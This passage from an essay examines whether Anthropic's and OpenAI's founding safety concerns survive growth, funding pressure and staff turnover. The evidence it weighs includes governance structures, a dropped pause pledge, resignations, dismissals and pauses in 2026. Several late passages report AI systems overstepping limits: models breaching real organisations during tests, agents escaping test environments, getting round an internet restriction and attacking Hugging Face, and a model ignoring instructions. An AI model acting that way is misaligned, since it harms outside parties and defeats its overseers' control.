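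The Los Angeles Times describes the founders' control as "designed to be impregnable" and says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. It notes that Google, whose founders were known for the motto "Don't be evil", faced charges from American regulators over users' privacy within seven years of going public. Google's case suggests that founders who keep control may themselves change, and none of the five share classes prevents that.

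### Pressure that votes do not stop

Anthropic's long-term commitments to pay for computing power add to the pressure from shareholders. The Los Angeles Times counts roughly $500 billion of deals that Anthropic cannot cancel, and Zinner puts all its contractual commitments at about $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to net about $117 billion from the listing, enough to cover the payments due in those twelve months. Later payments depend on revenue that a long pause would interrupt.

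Some of the same suppliers, including Google, AMD and Broadcom, also bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing. These shares carry no general voting rights, but the suppliers' contracts give them other rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw further financing. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The founders have protected themselves against a shareholder revolt, though that was perhaps never the most likely way for Anthropic to lose its caution. They have done much less about the pressure to pay bills and keep up with rivals. They also chose to order computers years ahead, which makes a future delay more expensive for the company, however sincere its leaders are.

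### Promises and conduct

Anthropic claims in its prospectus to have a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". If they always were, nobody would need a safety culture, because caution would also improve capability. The culture is therefore best judged by cases where the two seemed to conflict.

Critics most readily cite a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dropping the promise cost Anthropic no revenue and freed it from a possible future loss. The argument for the change is that a lone pause would let less careful companies go ahead. Mowshowitz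 finds the same thinking in the prospectus, which says Anthropic is willing to admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

That argument may be correct. It is also close to the founders' original reason for building powerful AI, so a believer in imprinting could call the change faithful to the founding. But a sincere firm would also come to believe the argument if competition were weakening its commitment to safety. New recruits do not explain the change, because the founders had authority over the policy and all seven were still there. The most likely cause seems to be incentives affecting the founders' own judgement. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and suggests that fundraising and competition drive decisions at Anthropic more than its formal safety structures do.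 The post identifies no clear procedure by which the company would decide to halt.

By contrast, Anthropic refused a deal that would have given the American armed forces unfettered use of its models, and it lost government contracts as a result. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the Department of War also applied a supply-chain designation to the company, and a federal court ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

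Axios doubts that the refusal lowered revenue overall, since Anthropic's Claude app then reached first place in the American app charts. But Anthropic's leaders could hardly have counted on that when they refused, so the loss they expected is a better test of their conviction than the actual result. The founders' authority is the natural explanation for the refusal. The staff may have mattered as well, because Anthropic had hired many people for their principles and might have lost many of them if it had signed. If so, selective hiring worked by giving the leaders a practical reason to refuse.

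However, the dispute was about what a customer could do with existing models. Anthropic could stand firm without letting a rival overtake it in research, the sacrifice that the dropped pledge had concerned.

Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos, its most capable model for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave safety as the reason, and it must have given up some sales. But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same to avoid the lawsuits and regulation that would follow if criminals used its product. Axios could not tell whether the decision reduced revenue, and without knowing that, outsiders cannot tell how much conviction the decision took.

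Much the same is true of the pause in the summer. On 30 July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In a post at the end of August, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", the company said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. That is a substantial delay when laboratories release new models every few months. But the company was about to list its shares, and a second incident could have damaged the sale. The founders' caution and the investors' interests both favoured a pause, so it doesn't show which the company was following. A pause after a worrying result that nobody outside the company knew about would be much stronger evidence of the founders'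 influence.

### The letter and the resignation

Those were all decisions by leaders. Employees' views are easier to see in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which asked the American government to lead an effort to pace AI development so that safeguards could keep up. Weinberg reports that many early employees had grown more alarmed about the technology, and some of them signed. One of them, Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's models, wrote that "a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society".

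Signing carried little risk in the short run. The letter asked for a slowdown led by the government, which need not put Anthropic behind its rivals. The signatories were also not defying their boss, since Amodei published an essay in September titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Yet people with tens of millions of dollars in shares were asking for a policy that could well reduce the shares' value. This is hard to explain by incentives, and it suggests that great paper wealth had not stopped the early staff from speaking out.

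The signatures could also provide the test that the prospectus cannot, because the signatories gave their names and a researcher could look up when each of them joined. Early employees were at most 18% of the company by September. If they supplied most of its signatures, each new intake would seem to share the founders' fears less than the last. If people who joined in 2025 and 2026 signed at about the same rate as early employees, hiring or socialisation would be working better than Amodei fears. Newcomers might hesitate to sign because it could seem presumptuous, so a modest gap would prove little.

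Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, gave up far more money for his opinion when he resigned in September 2026, two months before the listing, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. For scale, someone with the average 2024 grant on $1 million of stock who left halfway through vesting would forgo about $33 million.

Coxon's resignation is weak evidence about his former colleagues, since one departure from a company of 5,300 could reflect a private disagreement. It does show that Anthropic hired at least one person who put his convictions ahead of a great deal of money, and that it then lost him. On Schneider's account, the danger would come if others like him also left. Once Anthropic has reported its results for 2026, such employees will be able to sell a much larger part of their vested shares before leaving.

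## OpenAI: a founding mission and the people who left

Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. By 2026 OpenAI had lost most of its founders and much of several safety teams, but it still had a written mission and a non-profit in control. OpenAI is therefore a harder test of imprinting than Anthropic, whose founders are all still in charge.

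### From donations to equity

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that did not need to earn a financial return and could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The company had eleven founders, including its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

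Safety was only part of the mission. The founders wrote that AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, but they wrote more about publishing research and spreading the technology widely. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the announcement on launch day, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". OpenAI may have made the change within days, so the difference is weak evidence of later drift.

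OpenAI went much further in its 2018 Charter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

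A year later, OpenAI (2019) set up a company under the non-profit's control to raise billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It capped what investors and employees could earn, and said the structure would help it "attract employees with startup-like equity". The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. If someone put in $10 million and the stake grew to $3 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $2 billion. Because the cap would remove the reward for haste only after enormous success, it did little to weaken the ordinary reasons to release a product.

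Other safeguards applied from the start. All investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said its daily work would not change and that it would concentrate on new technology instead of commercial products, but it began selling access to its models the following year.

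The founding mission did not clearly forbid any of this. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) argued that OpenAI's founding statement would mainly attract people who think AGI is credible enough to justify decisive action. People who believe AGI may be near have reason to be careful, but also to raise money quickly so they can influence how it arrives. OpenAI could therefore have hired people who sincerely believed in its mission and still disagreed about how fast to go.

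### Six years of departures

The disagreement first split the company in 2020 and 2021, when the group that founded Anthropic left. The group included Jack Clark, who had told a House committee in 2018 that much of OpenAI's research was about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities, and had listed safety among its other contributions (Clark, 2018). Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, also left in 2021.

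More people left in 2024. The year before, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that safety had come second to products. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

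Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left by August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. SignalFire's figures imply that OpenAI's recruits in general leave at a rate of about 18% a year. At that rate, roughly four of the 30 would have left in eight months, instead of 14. Kokotajlo was a critic making a rough estimate from outside the company, and people could disagree about whose work counted as AGI safety. Even so, his estimate would have to be very wrong for the safety staff's departures to look like ordinary turnover.

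Some departures led to others. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who resigned later in 2024, was worried about how the culture had changed since many pivotal colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Schneider's theory predicts such departures once people like the founders no longer fit in. Steven Adler, whose exit Fortune (2025) reported in January, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble.

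People left for more varied reasons in 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she expected OpenAI to break its promises about advertisements because of the "economic engine" it was building, which is the incentive view. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure during a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches (Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Chen may be right, since a separate team can be easy to ignore. But the same person is now responsible for both safety and research progress, and may find it harder to object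 to a release.

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three researchers, at least two of whom worked on safety and alignment, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three deny breaking any rules, and one, Mikita Balesni, said he had lost his job for talking too much to outside safety organisations (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). All three had recently posted publicly about the dangers of AI. Another, Tomek Korbak, had written three weeks earlier that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right, but either way, colleagues who share the researchers' views may become more cautious about speaking.

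David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches, resigned the same week. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's culture was broken because it starts from optimism that problems can be solved as they arise. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

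Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was one of the longest-serving employees (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He must have joined in about the spring of 2023, more than seven years after the founding. OpenAI had around 100 employees in March 2019, about 770 in November 2023 and 4,500 in March 2026. Even if everyone employed in March 2019 had stayed, they would have made up only about 2% of the workforce in March 2026. The *Financial Times* reported a plan to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with most of the recruits going into product development, engineering, research and sales (The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*). The number of OpenAI staff who work on safety does not seem to be public.

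### The letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned after five days.

The employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might well have collapsed if Altman had stayed away. But so many employees signed that it is hard to infer anyone's motive. Even if half of the 770 cared only about money and all of them signed, at least 315 of the other 385, or 82%, must have signed too. Some probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, some because they did not want to be the only person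 on their team who refused, and some because they thought the directors were wrecking the best chance of developing AGI well.

The directors had also told staff very little. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a later account in *The Atlantic*, in which Sutskever told three directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board had learned of a breach of the company's procedures for safe releases too. Employees who knew none of this could have signed the letter even if they cared a great deal about safety. But Sutskever signed it as well, although he knew all of this and had voted to remove Altman.

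A researcher would need to know what each person could have sold in the offer to tell whether they signed for money or out of conviction. If newcomers with nothing to sell signed as quickly as colleagues with millions at stake, the sale was probably not the main reason people signed. That comparison would still not distinguish belief in the mission from loyalty or peer pressure.

The letter is better evidence about who held power. Every employee had agreed in writing that the Charter came before their own stake, and the directors had the legal authority to act on it. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. But they could not run a laboratory without its staff. Founders who give a board the power to stop the company therefore need enough employees who would stay if the board used that power.

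### The price of criticising OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which for many people was most of what they had earned there. OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019, the year it began offering equity, so they are an example of how an early choice can last even when it has nothing to do with the mission.

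Kokotajlo refused to sign and, by his own account, expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He then spoke to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at *Vox*, who made the practice public. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

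Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is strong evidence of conviction, since he could not have known then that he would keep his shares. The people who signed are much harder to judge. They may have had no complaint, needed the money, or thought they could do more good by staying on friendly terms with the company. OpenAI's motives are also unclear from the agreements. Many companies ask departing staff not to criticise them, and a lawyer may have drafted the clause without thinking about safety. But a company that wanted to hear about its mistakes had a good reason to drop the clause before a journalist found it.

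The agreements also make it harder to compare years. Former employees have criticised OpenAI much more since May 2024, and its culture may well have worsened, but people who left earlier had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The lack of public complaints from 2021 to 2023 is therefore weak evidence that staff were content. Unvested equity can also keep unhappy people in their jobs.

### Whether the concern left with the people

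By August 2024 only three of the eleven founders still worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Not every founder's departure counts as a loss of concern about safety. Musk left the board in 2018, before there was any equity to dispute, and others left to start companies or take up other research. Sutskever's exit matters more, because he had led both the company's research and its main effort to control future systems. The group that went to Anthropic were not among the eleven, but they worked at OpenAI while it was developing its Charter and its first safety research.

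Many of the people who held the founding concern left, but the concern persisted at OpenAI, since Robinson joined years after the Anthropic group had left and came to much the same conclusion. The *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that employees had warned executives about weak security and poor monitoring of models before some of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI replied that it takes security seriously and has internal channels for such concerns. The company evidently still attracts people who worry about safety, perhaps because its published mission leads them to expect that others there will too.

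If OpenAI keeps hiring people who care about safety but they leave after a few years, it will always have some employees who object but few who have been there long enough to have much authority. Its rivals may gain from these departures, since Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic in 2024.

### What survived in writing

Fortune (2026) reviewed the mission statements in OpenAI's filings and found that the founding goal from 2015, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", was still in those for 2018 and 2019. By then OpenAI was raising money from investors who expected a return. The non-profit itself owed investors nothing, so it could defend the phrase, but the phrase no longer described the organisation where most of the staff worked.

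OpenAI's Charter was still on its website in June 2026, including its promise to stop competing and help a rival. But OpenAI had published a new set of principles in April that, according to index.vn, left out the idea of stepping aside. The promise had become more relevant by then. In September Christiano cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. That is narrower than AGI as the Charter defines it, but it makes the promise's two-year trigger much less remote. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and shared its values, and it has never said that Anthropic qualifies.

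The non-profit's control has also survived, and it is more substantial. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024). A restructuring in October 2025 gave them ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.

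The Foundation also owns about 26% of the company, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake is worth about $220 billion, so a safety delay that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the Foundation about $22 billion. Under the cap, the non-profit already stood to gain if OpenAI was extremely successful, but now it gains or loses with every change in the share price, as investors do. Like a donor who has pledged shares, its directors may therefore have a charitable reason to dislike a delay.

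Christiano's return is the best sign that the structure can still help with safety. He joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 to serve on the committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Few companies would appoint a director who published such a view the same week he joined. The Foundation gave a former employee with serious concerns a position where he could act on them. However, he is only a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026).

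### The restraint of 2026

If OpenAI's founding concern still affects its decisions, the effect should be visible when caution is expensive. In August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in training its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, it stopped all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had frequently ignored instructions.

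OpenAI had thought about such decisions for years, which a believer in imprinting could cite as evidence. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. The company stopped its own runs in 2026 before any law required it to. But OpenAI had asked for standards that would also bind its competitors, and had not committed to pausing alone.

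Public incidents and outside pressure could also explain the restraint, without any influence from the founders. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the August pause came only after the attack was public. By the end of September OpenAI also faced inquiries by a senator and the Federal Trade Commission, and a series of public warnings from its own staff and Anthropic's. Any company in that position might slow down to avoid lawsuits and new regulation. If employees did warn executives before the agents escaped, as the *New York Times* reported, OpenAI had a chance to act on its founding concern when nobody outside was watching, and it doesn't seem to have done enough.

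The cancelled release is better evidence of conviction than the pauses, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a flagship product. But it was able to launch GPT-6.1 Sol instead, at a fifth of Astra's price, and releasing an unreliable model during several investigations would have been a large commercial risk. Cancelling another model after the investigations had ended and customers had lost interest in the subject would be more persuasive.

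OpenAI's plans to list its shares are just as hard to interpret. It filed confidentially in June 2026 and said a listing might take a while because some things were easier to do as a private company (Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), *OpenAI files for IPO*). Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina (2026)) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing work on safety and alignment (Stan (2026), *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. Investors had shown less interest than it hoped, and it had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion (EconoTimes (2026), *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Altman may have meant what he said in September, but the company already had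 a financial reason to wait.
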